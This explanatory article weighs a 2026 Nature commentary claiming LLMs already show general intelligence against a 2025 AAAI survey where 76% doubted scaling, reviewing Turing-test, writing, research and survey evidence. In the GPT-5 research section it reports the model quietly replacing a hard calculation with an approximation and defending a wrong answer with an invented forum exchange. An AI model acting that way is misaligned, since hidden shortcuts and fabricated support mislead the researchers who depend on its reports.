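# The 2026 Nature commentary on AGI and the survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted scaling

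## The two claims and how they came to be compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad, human-level cognitive ability, unlike a program that can only play chess. People disagree about how broad the ability must be and which human it should be compared with. In IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) set a demanding standard, describing a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities "across any task". In the July 2026 version, they still call AGI hypothetical and report no consensus among academics on what would qualify.

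In February 2026, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in Nature that AGI already exists. Eleven months earlier, an association of AI researchers had published a survey in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The two claims appear at first to contradict each other.

The systems being debated are mainly large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text, and now often images and other data. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Scaling means improving such a model by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. The Turing test also comes up throughout the debate. Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", in which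 a judge converses by text and tries to tell whether the other party is a human or a machine.

### The commentary and the survey

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that people credit one another with general intelligence because of what they can do across many fields, and that LLMs can now do as much. Eddy Keming Chen, the lead author, is a philosopher of science. Mikhail Belkin works on the theory of machine learning, Leon Bergen is a linguist and computer scientist, and David Danks works across data science, philosophy and policy. Nature invited the piece as a Comment, as Erika Johnson recounts in the university's account, and it grew out of about a year of discussion among the four. It was online by 3 February, when a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*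 (2026), drew attention to it, and it filled pages 36 to 40 of that week's printed issue. It is an opinion article that reports no new experiment, so its conclusion is not a research finding, even though it appeared in Nature.

The survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society whose annual conference is among the largest in the field. It was part of the society's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, then the association's president, picked 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 on chapters covering 17 topics. AAAI also sent a questionnaire to its whole community, and 475 people responded. Each chapter ends with a summary of their answers, and the 76% figure appears in the summary for the chapter on AGI. Like the commentary, the survey records opinion,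 so the comparison is between the considered judgement of four people and the quick judgement of several hundred.

### How the comparison spread

Chen and his co-authors made the comparison themselves. Near the start of the commentary, after listing what LLMs have achieved, they cite the 76% and ask what explains the "disconnect". They offer three explanations: the definitions of AGI are ambiguous, the prospect of AGI frightens people, and commercial interests distort the assessment. Under the first, the two groups may simply mean different things by the word. But they don't consider the time that passed between the survey and the commentary. Their question assumes that both groups were assessing the same systems and that one group misjudged them, which the dates make doubtful.

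The verdict was reported much more widely than the comparison with the survey. On the day of publication, Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, ran *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quoted the central sentence with its qualification intact, saying that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems "that are generally intelligent". Johnson set out the argument at length for the university but left out the survey. So did one of the fuller magazine reports, Mindplex's *Turing’s Ghost in the Machine* (2026), published on 5 February. Its writer goes through the evidence and several of the ten objections that the commentary answers, and mentions that some philosophers found the definition of general intelligence too inclusive, but also calls the four authors' agreement a "consensus", which would have seemed odd if the report had mentioned that 76% of the surveyed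 researchers doubted scaling.

By 19 February the claim had also expanded. In *La inteligencia artificial cruzó el umbral humano* (2026), an opinion column in Argentina's La Nación, a lawyer wrote that AI had crossed the human threshold and was beginning to choose for itself. Chen and his co-authors treat autonomy as a separate matter that adds nothing to a system's intelligence. The column also doesn't mention the survey, and its readers could easily have concluded that prejudice was the only reason to reject the verdict.

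The press had already covered the survey a year earlier. In March 2025 the popular science site Live Science ran a story headlined *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, which was much starker than anything in the AAAI report. The business magazine Fortune was more careful. Its story of 28 March (Fortune, 2025) kept the phrase "scaling up current approaches", alongside a remark by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs".

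### Three wordings of one result

These versions of the 76% differ in whose opinion it was and in what those people doubted.

| Where | Who doubted | What they doubted would lead to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI, March 2025 | "respondents" | "scaling up current AI approaches" |
| Live Science, March 2025 | "industry experts" | "current approaches"; one sentence later, the scaling up of LLMs |
| Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | "leading researchers" | scaling up current AI approaches |

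The original phrase is about scaling, so a respondent could call that "unlikely" to succeed and still believe that adding one good new idea to an LLM would be enough. The AAAI report blurs this distinction in the sentence that gives the 76% figure, where it presents the result as a sign of doubt about whether "current machine learning paradigms are sufficient for achieving general intelligence". That stronger doubt, about the whole way of building AI, does not follow from the answers.

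Live Science made two changes to the claim, and only one of them distorts it. Replacing "current AI approaches" with "large language models" narrows the claim, but the narrower claim follows from the wider one, because anyone who thinks scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI must think the same of scaling up LLMs. If anything, a question about LLMs only should have drawn more than 76%. The distortion comes from dropping the words "scaling up", as the story's opening sentence does. "Dead end" suggests that nothing built on current approaches will produce AGI, which does not follow from the claim that scaling them up will not. The label "industry experts" is also wrong, since 67% of the respondents gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate laboratory.

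The commentary keeps the survey's phrase "scaling up" but describes the respondents as "leading researchers". That description would fit the 24 panel members, among them Stuart Russell, Rodney Brooks and Eric Horvitz, but the 76% figure comes from the community survey, where about a fifth of respondents were students. The changed description makes the disagreement more puzzling, because a disagreement with a field's leaders calls for an explanation, while one with a mixed group of its members may not.

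### When the claims would contradict each other

Someone could easily accept the commentary's verdict and also agree with the 76% unless three conditions all hold: AGI means the same thing in both claims, both groups are judging the same systems, and today's systems count as scaled-up versions of the approaches of early 2025. Even then, the conflict would be between a forecast and an outcome. The respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely", which doesn't rule the outcome out, so the arrival of AGI by scaling would count against their judgement without showing that it was unreasonable when they made it.

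The two claims may rest on different meanings of AGI. Johnson reports that the four authors require breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them, but not perfection or mastery of every task, because no individual human has either. A survey respondent who had something like IBM's "any task" in mind could agree with them about every ability of every model and still deny that AGI had arrived. A reply to the commentary on a personal blog, *Turing cycles* (2026), similarly complains that the authors begin with "general intelligence" and slip into writing "AGI". The slip matters because the survey was about AGI, and many people use that term for something more demanding than the flexible competence of an ordinary person.

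Public use of the word has not settled since. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) contrasted that remark with recent research to the contrary. Huang repeated the claim in September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Neither man named a definition or a test, as the comparison in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) shows.

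Whether the two groups were judging the same systems is easier to decide, because the dates are known:

- **Summer 2024 to spring 2025.** The AAAI panel works on its report, and the association runs the survey.
- **By 7 March 2025.** Rossi has announced the finished report at the association's annual conference, according to a notice of that date by Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*.
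- **March 2025.** Another group at UC San Diego reports that judges in a Turing test took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.
- **July 2025.** OpenAI and Google DeepMind announce gold-medal scores for their models on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students.
- **February 2026.** Nature publishes the commentary.
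- **September 2026.** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra.

The respondents therefore answered before the olympiad results existed, and the Turing-test result also came out too late to affect their answers. Both results are central to the commentary. Chen and his co-authors rank evidence by level, with the Turing test at the lowest level and the olympiad medals at the next, that of an expert. They were considering the models of late 2025, while the respondents knew those of 2024 and the first weeks of 2025. So the second condition fails, and the survey cannot be treated as a rejection of the commentary's conclusion. Nobody asked the 475 respondents whether the models of 2026 are generally intelligent, and some may well have changed their minds.

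The respondents are still partly answerable for their forecast, because a forecast is meant to cover systems that its makers have not yet seen. If scaling produced the later models, their abilities are fair evidence of whether the 76% judged well. The third condition is the hardest to apply, because the approaches were changing while the survey was under way.

The AAAI report's chapter on reasoning mentions research on "large reasoning models" and cites a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, only weeks old at the time, on teaching LLMs to reason by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The olympiad models came out of the same line of work. The survey's phrase "current AI approaches" can be read as including this method or leaving it out. If a respondent in early 2025 included it,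 the later models are largely that approach with more computing power, and the forecast covers them. But a respondent might just as well have taken "scaling up" to mean larger runs of pretraining, the first and biggest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict its data. On that reading, the models of 2026 improved partly through a different method, and someone who doubted scaling in March 2025 could accept the commentary's verdict a year later without retracting that doubt.

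## The argument that general intelligence has been reached

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". It doesn't specify which human, and a good deal depends on that. Set out as premises, their case is as follows:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence consists of enough breadth across domains, which include science and creative work as well as mathematics and language, and enough depth within them. Nobody can say exactly how much is enough, but clear cases anchor the idea: humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates.
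3. People infer general intelligence in one another from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head.
4. Current LLMs show the same kind of behaviour, over a comparable range of domains and to a comparable depth.
5. In people, the best explanation of this behaviour is general intelligence, and the same explanation is the best one for LLMs.

The authors conclude that current LLMs have general intelligence. Johnson quotes Chen's own summary, which is conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

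The condition matters because some people deny that even humans have general intelligence. The authors call that view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They assume, as they think Turing would have, that humans qualify. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting under the Daily Nous post, doubted the appeal to Turing. In his 1950 paper, Turing asked whether machines can think, and by Easwaran's count he used the word "intelligence" only once after the title. Easwaran thought that by intelligence Turing probably meant behaving suitably in a range of circumstances, and quickly enough to be useful. The disagreement about Turing matters little here, since most people who argue about AGI assume that humans have general intelligence.

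The last step is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Someone who sees wet streets in the morning reasonably infers that it rained, but will be wrong if a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by. Similarly, premises 1 to 4 could all be true and the conclusion false if something other than general intelligence explained what LLMs do. An opponent can therefore either deny that LLMs behave as generally intelligent people do or propose a different explanation of their behaviour.

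Patrick Lin, another philosopher who commented at Daily Nous, thought after a quick look that the argument depended on the Turing test and on behaviourism, the view that being intelligent is nothing more than behaving in certain ways. The authors need only the weaker claim that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, and they treat the Turing test as their least demanding evidence. They also point out that LLMs have done more than anyone asks of a person. People credit a stranger who talks sensibly on a train with general intelligence without first asking them to solve an olympiad problem, although they may need so little evidence because they already know a lot about humans.

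### Four things the authors do not require

Chen and colleagues reject four common requirements for a generally intelligent machine. It need not be perfect, because few humans know everything even about their own field. It need not be universal, since humans are considered intelligent even though they lack some abilities of other species, such as an octopus's independent control of its eight arms. It need not be similar to humans, since the human brain is only one way to build a thinking system. Finally, it need not be superintelligent, or exceed human ability. Chen told the university that the debate often confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

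With these exclusions, the authors compare an LLM with one competent person, not with the best expert in every field. Each exclusion is reasonable by itself, but together they make it hard to say which failures would count against the conclusion. Suppose a model solves olympiad problems but fails at a simple task that every ten-year-old can do. The authors could reply that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or universality, or that the machine works differently from a child. Enough failures of this kind would show a lack of breadth, but the authors don't say how many, and they regard any exact threshold as arbitrary. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on how wide a range of ability the evidence covers.

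### Three levels of evidence

The authors don't think that any single test settles the matter. They describe three levels of evidence, and their confidence in a system grows as it meets more demanding ones:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, the solution of PhD-level problems in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
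- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The 2026 Nature commentary argues that the leading LLMs already meet the first two levels. It made no such claim about the superhuman level in February 2026, though later models may have changed that. Its conclusion doesn't depend on the superhuman level, because very few humans have ever made a revolutionary discovery. The commentary also answers ten objections: that LLMs are only parrots, lack a model of the world, understand only words, have no body, lack agency, have no sense of self, learn inefficiently, hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact), bring too little economic benefit, and have an intelligence too alien to count.

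Besides the olympiad medals, the commentary's evidence includes a Turing test, a comparison of literary prose, a collection of research case studies and a study of statistical prediction. The commentary argues that an LLM combines breadth and depth as a person does, but each of these four involved a different model or group of models, so adding up the results would overstate what any one model had shown. The gap may be small in practice, because newer general-purpose models tend to keep the abilities of older ones, but nobody in these studies tested one model on all four kinds of task.

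### Passing as human

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), the UC San Diego study that tested GPT-4.5, used the three-party version of Turing's game. (This Bergen is the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen, not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary.) An interrogator exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the human. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific. The median game of the 1,023 analyzed lasted 4.2 minutes and contained only eight messages.

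The machines in the test were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. The researchers tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with two prompts each. The plain prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to pass as human, and gave it some facts about the game and the news. The persona prompt also told it to act as a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world. This persona had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

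| System | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa, plain prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The figures are the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, so random guessing would produce 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored well above that in both groups. Without it, GPT-4.5 fell to 36%, and its lead over ELIZA was not statistically reliable in either group. Even so, machines had improved considerably in a short time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a public online test two years earlier in which GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, while real humans passed in 66%.

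These results are rather weak evidence of general intelligence. GPT-4o knows and can do far more than ELIZA, yet the two scored about the same, so the scores can't be measuring general ability. The interrogators' choices help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of the 2025 games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and the reason they gave most often for a verdict was linguistic style. Some picked ELIZA because they thought an AI would never be so rude. When interrogators took ignorance as a sign of a human, they were often right, and the persona prompt told the model not to claim much knowledge. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

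They also argue that superficial tricks can't explain the whole result, because in every game the model had to seem more human than a real person who was trying just as hard. That seems right, since a model that can play a character from written instructions while strangers question it has a good command of conversation, and the commentary's first level requires little more than that. For the same reason, the 36% shouldn't count heavily against GPT-4.5. Interrogators could have recognised the plain version by its style rather than by any lack of ability.

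Eight messages are too few to show whether the model could keep a long conversation coherent. The researchers also did not recruit expert interrogators or offer a reward for correct verdicts, either of which might have made the game harder for the machines. Few interrogators said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, but those who did identified the human most reliably.

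### Literary prose at the expert level

The commentary places competent creative work at the expert level, relying on a finding that readers preferred LLM prose to that of trained writers. That preference depended on who was reading and how the researchers had prepared the model. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which offer the highest usual degree in creative writing. The writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed description of the new passage's content.

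Two groups of readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. One group was the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and the other was 516 college-educated readers from Prolific. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised collection of text. They made 30 versions, each trained on the complete works of one living author, excluding the original passages that the human writers had been imitating.

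| Readers | Judging | AI preferred, prompt only | AI preferred, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA-trained | quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General | closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General | quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

(The study gives odds ratios for the prompt-only condition, and the percentages in that column follow from them.)

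The trained readers rejected the prose of ordinary chatbots by nearly three to one and changed their minds only after the chatbots were fine-tuned. The general readers slightly preferred the chatbots' writing overall, even before the fine-tuning, but they barely agreed with one another about which passage in a pair was better.

Fine-tuning worked partly by removing habits that trained readers disliked, especially clichés. An AI-writing detector flagged 97% of the passages from the prompted models and 3% from the fine-tuned ones. The amount of text available from an author made almost no difference, and the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words with it was $81.

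*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar experiment, with the same reversal among expert readers, and adds interviews with the writers. After learning that they had preferred the AI's work, many of them suggested that the value of writing might lie in the human experience of making it. Someone can hold that view and still accept that the AI wrote the better passage.

The winning passages are weak support for the argument about general intelligence because they came from 30 specialised models, each trained to imitate a single author. The prompted general-purpose models, whose breadth the argument needs, lost badly with the readers best able to judge. A defender of the commentary can reply that human writers specialise too, and that an MFA is also extra training. This reply has some force, because such cheap training would hardly have been enough if the general model had not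 already had most of the ability. But the task was narrow. Someone else had already decided what would happen in each passage, and Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the LLMs of the time could not sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without human steering. The general-purpose models were also well behind the best of early 2026, so their defeat is little evidence of how a newer model would have done with the same brief.

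### Research with GPT-5

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) collects case studies that are better evidence of breadth. GPT-5, mostly in its more powerful Pro version, contributed to work in mathematics, physics, biology and computer science without special training for any of them. But this was not a controlled experiment. Scientists wrote up their own sessions, and several of them work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-5. The collection also gives no overall success rate, so it shows what the model was able to do but not how often it would do so.

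One of the cleaner cases concerns gradient descent, a method that finds the minimum of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper studied the new question of how large the steps can be if each drop in the function's value is to be no bigger than the one before. Its first version proved that any step size up to 1/L is safe, where L measures how sharply the slope can change, and that sizes above 1.75/L can fail. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 Pro that version and asked it to improve the result. After about 17 minutes, it produced a correct proof that sizes up to 1.5/L are safe. A second version of the paper had by then proved the best possible value, 1.75/L, but Bubeck checked that the model had not searched the web for it. He estimates that most experts would have needed a few days to get as far as GPT-5 did.

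The model also helped to settle a question that was still open, number 848 in an online list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Take a set of whole numbers up to some large N, and suppose that whenever you multiply two members a and b and add 1, the square of some prime divides the result. The two members may be the same number. Erdős's conjecture was that no such set is larger than the set of numbers that leave a remainder of 7 when you divide them by 25, which make up 4% of all whole numbers. The proof grew in stages:

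1. The condition applies to a number paired with itself, so the square of a prime must divide a² + 1 for every member a. This alone limits the set to about 10.5% of the numbers up to N. Wouter van Doorn, a contributor to the website, had already noticed it.
2. GPT-5's idea was to suppose that the set contains even one number b outside the expected pattern. Every other member a must then satisfy the condition on ab + 1 as well, which brings the limit down to about 5.5%.
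3. If b is even, ab + 1 is odd, so 4 cannot divide it, and the limit falls to about 3.8%. That is less than 4%, so a set of the largest possible size contains no such b. Mathematicians completed the proof with more arguments of this kind.

GPT-5 made numerous errors when developing its idea further. The prompt that led to the idea also drew on a comment by another contributor, Stijn Cambie. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who describe the case, call the model's step "sandwiched between two layers of human mathematics".

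GPT-5 did a larger share of the work on an open problem about networks that grow one node at a time. Each node has a hidden label, and one of the two labels attracts new connections w times as strongly as the other. The problem is to work out w from the shape of the finished network, without seeing the labels. The researchers ran GPT-5 in a harness, software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. It settled on counting the leaves, the nodes with only one connection, and showed that their share of all nodes approaches

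3(w + 1)² / (2(w + 2)(2w + 1)).

This rises steadily from two thirds when w is 1 towards three quarters as w grows, so anyone who counts the leaves of a large enough network can work out w. No human had suggested looking at leaves. The main ideas of the proof came from the model, though the researchers had to fill in some details. This was the first open problem from that series that the researchers had tried.

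There are also cases outside mathematics. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz showed GPT-5 Pro a figure from an experiment that had puzzled his laboratory for years, and it proposed a mechanism that could explain the result. Brian Spears, a fusion physicist, used GPT-5 to build and test a model of burning fuel in six hours. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a month or two with two good postdoctoral researchers. He had to watch GPT-5 closely because it sometimes replaced a hard calculation with an approximation that gave the expected trend, without mentioning the change.

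The physicist Alexandru Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole, and it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. After solving an easier version of the problem in flat space, it found the full set in 18 minutes. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had no reason to try the easier version first.

In another case, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code. It first defended a wrong answer with faulty arguments, including an invented exchange on a web forum. When they challenged it, it gave an elegant and correct proof of part of the answer. The two researchers thought the result was new, but the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5 hadn't mentioned him. Even specialists can find it hard to tell a new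 argument from a remembered one, though this case doesn't show that GPT-5's other proofs had hidden sources.

The most careful estimate of GPT-5's depth comes from Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge. When he had a precise question, GPT-5 was fast and often right. It proved one useful statement in 22 seconds, which Gowers thinks saved one to three hours, and it quickly found the flaws in several constructions he proposed. It did worse on vaguer questions, where it would agree that a sketchy idea worked and then write out details that were wrong. Gowers compares it to a knowledgeable research supervisor who makes helpful suggestions in a meeting. By his rule, such a supervisor has not done enough to be a co-author, who must struggle with the problem and find something that standard expertise would not supply.

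That comparison supports the claim that LLMs had reached the expert level. Anyone who could act as a well-informed supervisor for Gowers and also help a fusion physicist and an immunologist would count as generally intelligent. But the comparison doesn't establish that GPT-5 could have done research alone. In nearly every case an expert chose the problem, judged which answers were worth pursuing and caught the mistakes, so the expert deserves part of the credit. By the commentary's standard this gap isn't serious, because the authors hold that a system can be intelligent without choosing its own goals. It matters more to anyone who thinks that noticing one's own mistakes is part of expertise.

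### Learning a pattern from the prompt

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested LLMs on sequences of symbols that a computer had newly generated at random. Such sequences are much less likely to be in a model's training data than the ideas behind a proof or a style of prose, which may have appeared there many times. They studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay the same.

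A hidden Markov model works like a machine with several internal states. At each step it moves to a new state with fixed probabilities, then prints a symbol with probabilities that depend on its state. An observer sees only the symbols and has to predict the next one. The researchers set up 234 such machines, with between 2 and 64 states, and generated 4,096 sequences of 2,048 symbols from each. They gave open LLMs from the Qwen and Llama families between 4 and 2,048 symbols and measured how well they predicted the next. For comparison, they gave the Viterbi algorithm the machine's true probabilities and used its accuracy as the theoretical best.

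The LLMs reliably came close to that best performance when entropy was low, meaning that the machine's moves and symbols were fairly predictable, and mixing was fast, meaning that the influence of its starting state faded quickly. The researchers controlled mixing with a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of that influence that remains after each step. At 0.5 the influence halves with every step, and at 0.99 it takes about 69 steps to halve. Where mixing was slow and entropy high, the LLMs learned late or not at all, though the Viterbi algorithm also did worse there. Over a range of settings, the LLMs learned faster and more steadily than standard statistical methods working from the same data.

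The researchers then tested the LLM on predicting animals' choices. In one experiment, mice turned a wheel towards an image on the left or right of a screen to earn water. After seeing more than 1,000 trials, the LLM predicted a mouse's next choice with an average accuracy of 86.2%, compared with 82.2% for a model that neuroscientists had built for the task. The LLM did much worse with rats that had no image to guide them and had to learn from rewards whose odds kept drifting. Its predictions hardly improved with more data and remained far less accurate than the best specialised model's.

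These results count against the idea that LLMs can only repeat what they have read, since nobody had written the random sequences before. They also show some breadth, because an ability learned from language carries over to predicting the behaviour of mice. But they are weak evidence of general intelligence. Predicting the next item in a sequence is what LLMs are trained to do in pretraining, and people don't judge one another's intelligence by asking for the next of 2,000 random symbols, which almost nobody could give. The comparison with the standard methods used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion parameters. If a model of that size can do this, the ability doesn't distinguish the leading LLMs from systems that nobody would call generally intelligent.

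## What the 2025 survey asked and who answered

Chen and his co-authors ask what explains the "disconnect" between their verdict and the views of other researchers, and they use a single percentage to represent those views. How well it represents them depends on how many people gave that answer, how they came to take part and how they understood the question.

### How AAAI collected the answers

Rossi and her panel wrote the AAAI report's chapters with help from 15 other contributors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Peter Norvig for the chapter on AGI. The panel held monthly calls and met once in person, in January 2025. The percentages come from the community survey, which the association's office staff prepared and sent out. Rossi writes in her introduction that she also wanted the opinion of "the entire AAAI community". Meredith Ellison, the association's executive director, similarly said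 in Association Adviser's *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026) that she thought it important to include as much of the community as possible, "not just the smaller cadre of experts".

Rossi doesn't explain in the introduction how AAAI invited people. The invitation probably went to AAAI's members, because *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025) and Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* both describe the data as coming from them. The introduction doesn't give the number of invitations either, so readers can't calculate a response rate. The association's 2026 conference in Singapore drew 10,000 people, according to Association Adviser, which suggests the 475 respondents were a small part of the community AAAI hoped to hear from.

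The introduction also gives no dates for the survey, which must have run between summer 2024, when the panel began work, and the association's conference in late February and early March 2025. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, during that period, in September 2024. Anyone who answered before the release would have had ordinary chatbots in mind, but by February respondents could already have used a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems.

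Of the respondents, 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. The 76% figure combines answers from professors and students, including both people who build LLMs and people who work on quite different kinds of AI.

### How many people answered on AGI

Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. For most topics where AAAI gives a figure, fewer than half of respondents answered. Slightly over 55% answered questions on reasoning, 31% on embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot), and 36% on *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on exaggerated claims about AI.

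The chapter on ethics and safety doesn't state what share of the 475 respondents answered its questions, but its percentages suggest that 160 did, or about a third. For example, 79 and 115 people out of 160 would give the reported 49.38% and 71.88%, and nearly all the other figures in the chapter's summary also fit a group of 160.

In the AGI chapter, the sentence with the 76% figure refers only to "the majority of respondents" and doesn't give their number. In the other chapters, "respondents" means the people who chose that chapter's topic. The familiar claim that 76% of 475 researchers doubted scaling is therefore unsupported. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* states it in almost those words, and Live Science makes the same assumption. All 475 may have answered on AGI, but the topic would then have been far more popular than those whose shares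 are known.

The possible numbers differ a good deal:

| If this share answered on AGI | People answering | People doubting scaling | Doubters as a share of all 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31%, as for embodied AI | 147 | 112 | 24% |
| One third | 158 | 120 | 25% |
| 55%, as for reasoning | 261 | 199 | 42% |
| Everyone | 475 | 361 | 76% |

If a third of the 475 respondents answered the question, about 120 people expressed doubt about scaling, though the press reported hundreds, and the other 317 expressed no view. The doubters would still be a majority of all respondents if at least 118 of those 317, or 37%, agreed with them. So it's fairly likely that most respondents doubted scaling, but the exact percentage is much less certain.

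The smaller number would also make the result less precise. The usual margin of error around 76% is about four percentage points for a random sample of 475 people and about seven for a random sample of 158. But these margins account only for random sampling error, and AAAI did not draw a random sample. Respondents selected themselves twice, first by returning the questionnaire and then by choosing AGI from the list of topics.

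Other chapters show the effect of the second choice. Among those who answered on reasoning, 79% considered it relevant to their own research. For embodied AI, 74% considered the topic at least somewhat relevant, and for the perception of AI, 72% did. People evidently tended to choose topics close to their work. The chapters on embodied AI and on perception both include a warning that their respondents are self-selected and that readers must keep the bias in mind. The same caution applies to AGI, though it's hard to guess which way the bias ran, because researchers trying to build AGI and researchers tired of hearing about it both had a reason to choose the topic.

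### The other results on AGI

The scaling question was one of several about AGI. The TechSpot report *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, by zohaibahd, gives three other results:

- **Priorities.** 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% chose the pursuit of AGI.
- **Ownership.** 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be publicly owned.
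- **A halt.** 70% opposed stopping AGI research until full safety mechanisms are in place.

The results on ownership and a halt suggest that many respondents thought people might build AGI, though sceptics could have answered the ownership question hypothetically. The 70% figure also suggests that most respondents did not want the field to give up on AGI. They could doubt that scaling would achieve it and still want the research to continue.

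The 77% who put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first may still be interested in AGI. Since the two shares add up to 100%, respondents apparently had to choose one option, but the options don't exclude each other. A researcher who wanted both would presumably have chosen the balance of risk and benefit because it sounds more responsible. TechSpot describes the other 23% as researchers who "are focused on directly pursuing AGI", but the question was about what people thought should come first, not what they were working on.

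Journalists drew different lessons from the same answers. Gizmodo wrote in its headline that AI was on "the wrong path", while the technology site RTInsights titled its story *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. The RTInsights title is closer to AAAI's own summary, which describes a "cautious yet forward-moving approach".

### What "unlikely" leaves open

The 76% combines two answers, "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and neither corresponds to a specific probability. One person might call a 40% chance unlikely, and another might mean that success is almost out of the question. If every doubter put the chance at 30% and everyone else put it at 70%, the group's average estimate would be about 40%. If the doubters put it at 5% instead, the average would fall to about 21%, but the published figure would still be 76%.

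The question as reported also gives no time frame. Someone who expected scaling to take 60 years to reach AGI might have answered "unlikely" if they were thinking of the next decade, or "likely" if they were thinking of the next century. Without a deadline, the doubters could never be proved right, because a defender of scaling could always ask for more time.

The published result doesn't define AGI either, and Rossi remarked in IBM's *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI". The 76% therefore can't show how many respondents would have rejected the commentary's claim, even about the models that existed when they answered.

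AI researchers may also have been judging out-of-date systems. Henry Kautz, the computer scientist who chaired the report's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems. He thought that the perception of AI lags a year or two behind the technology. This was his impression, and he wasn't discussing the scaling question. But if he was right, many respondents had the models of 2023 in mind when they assessed "current AI approaches".

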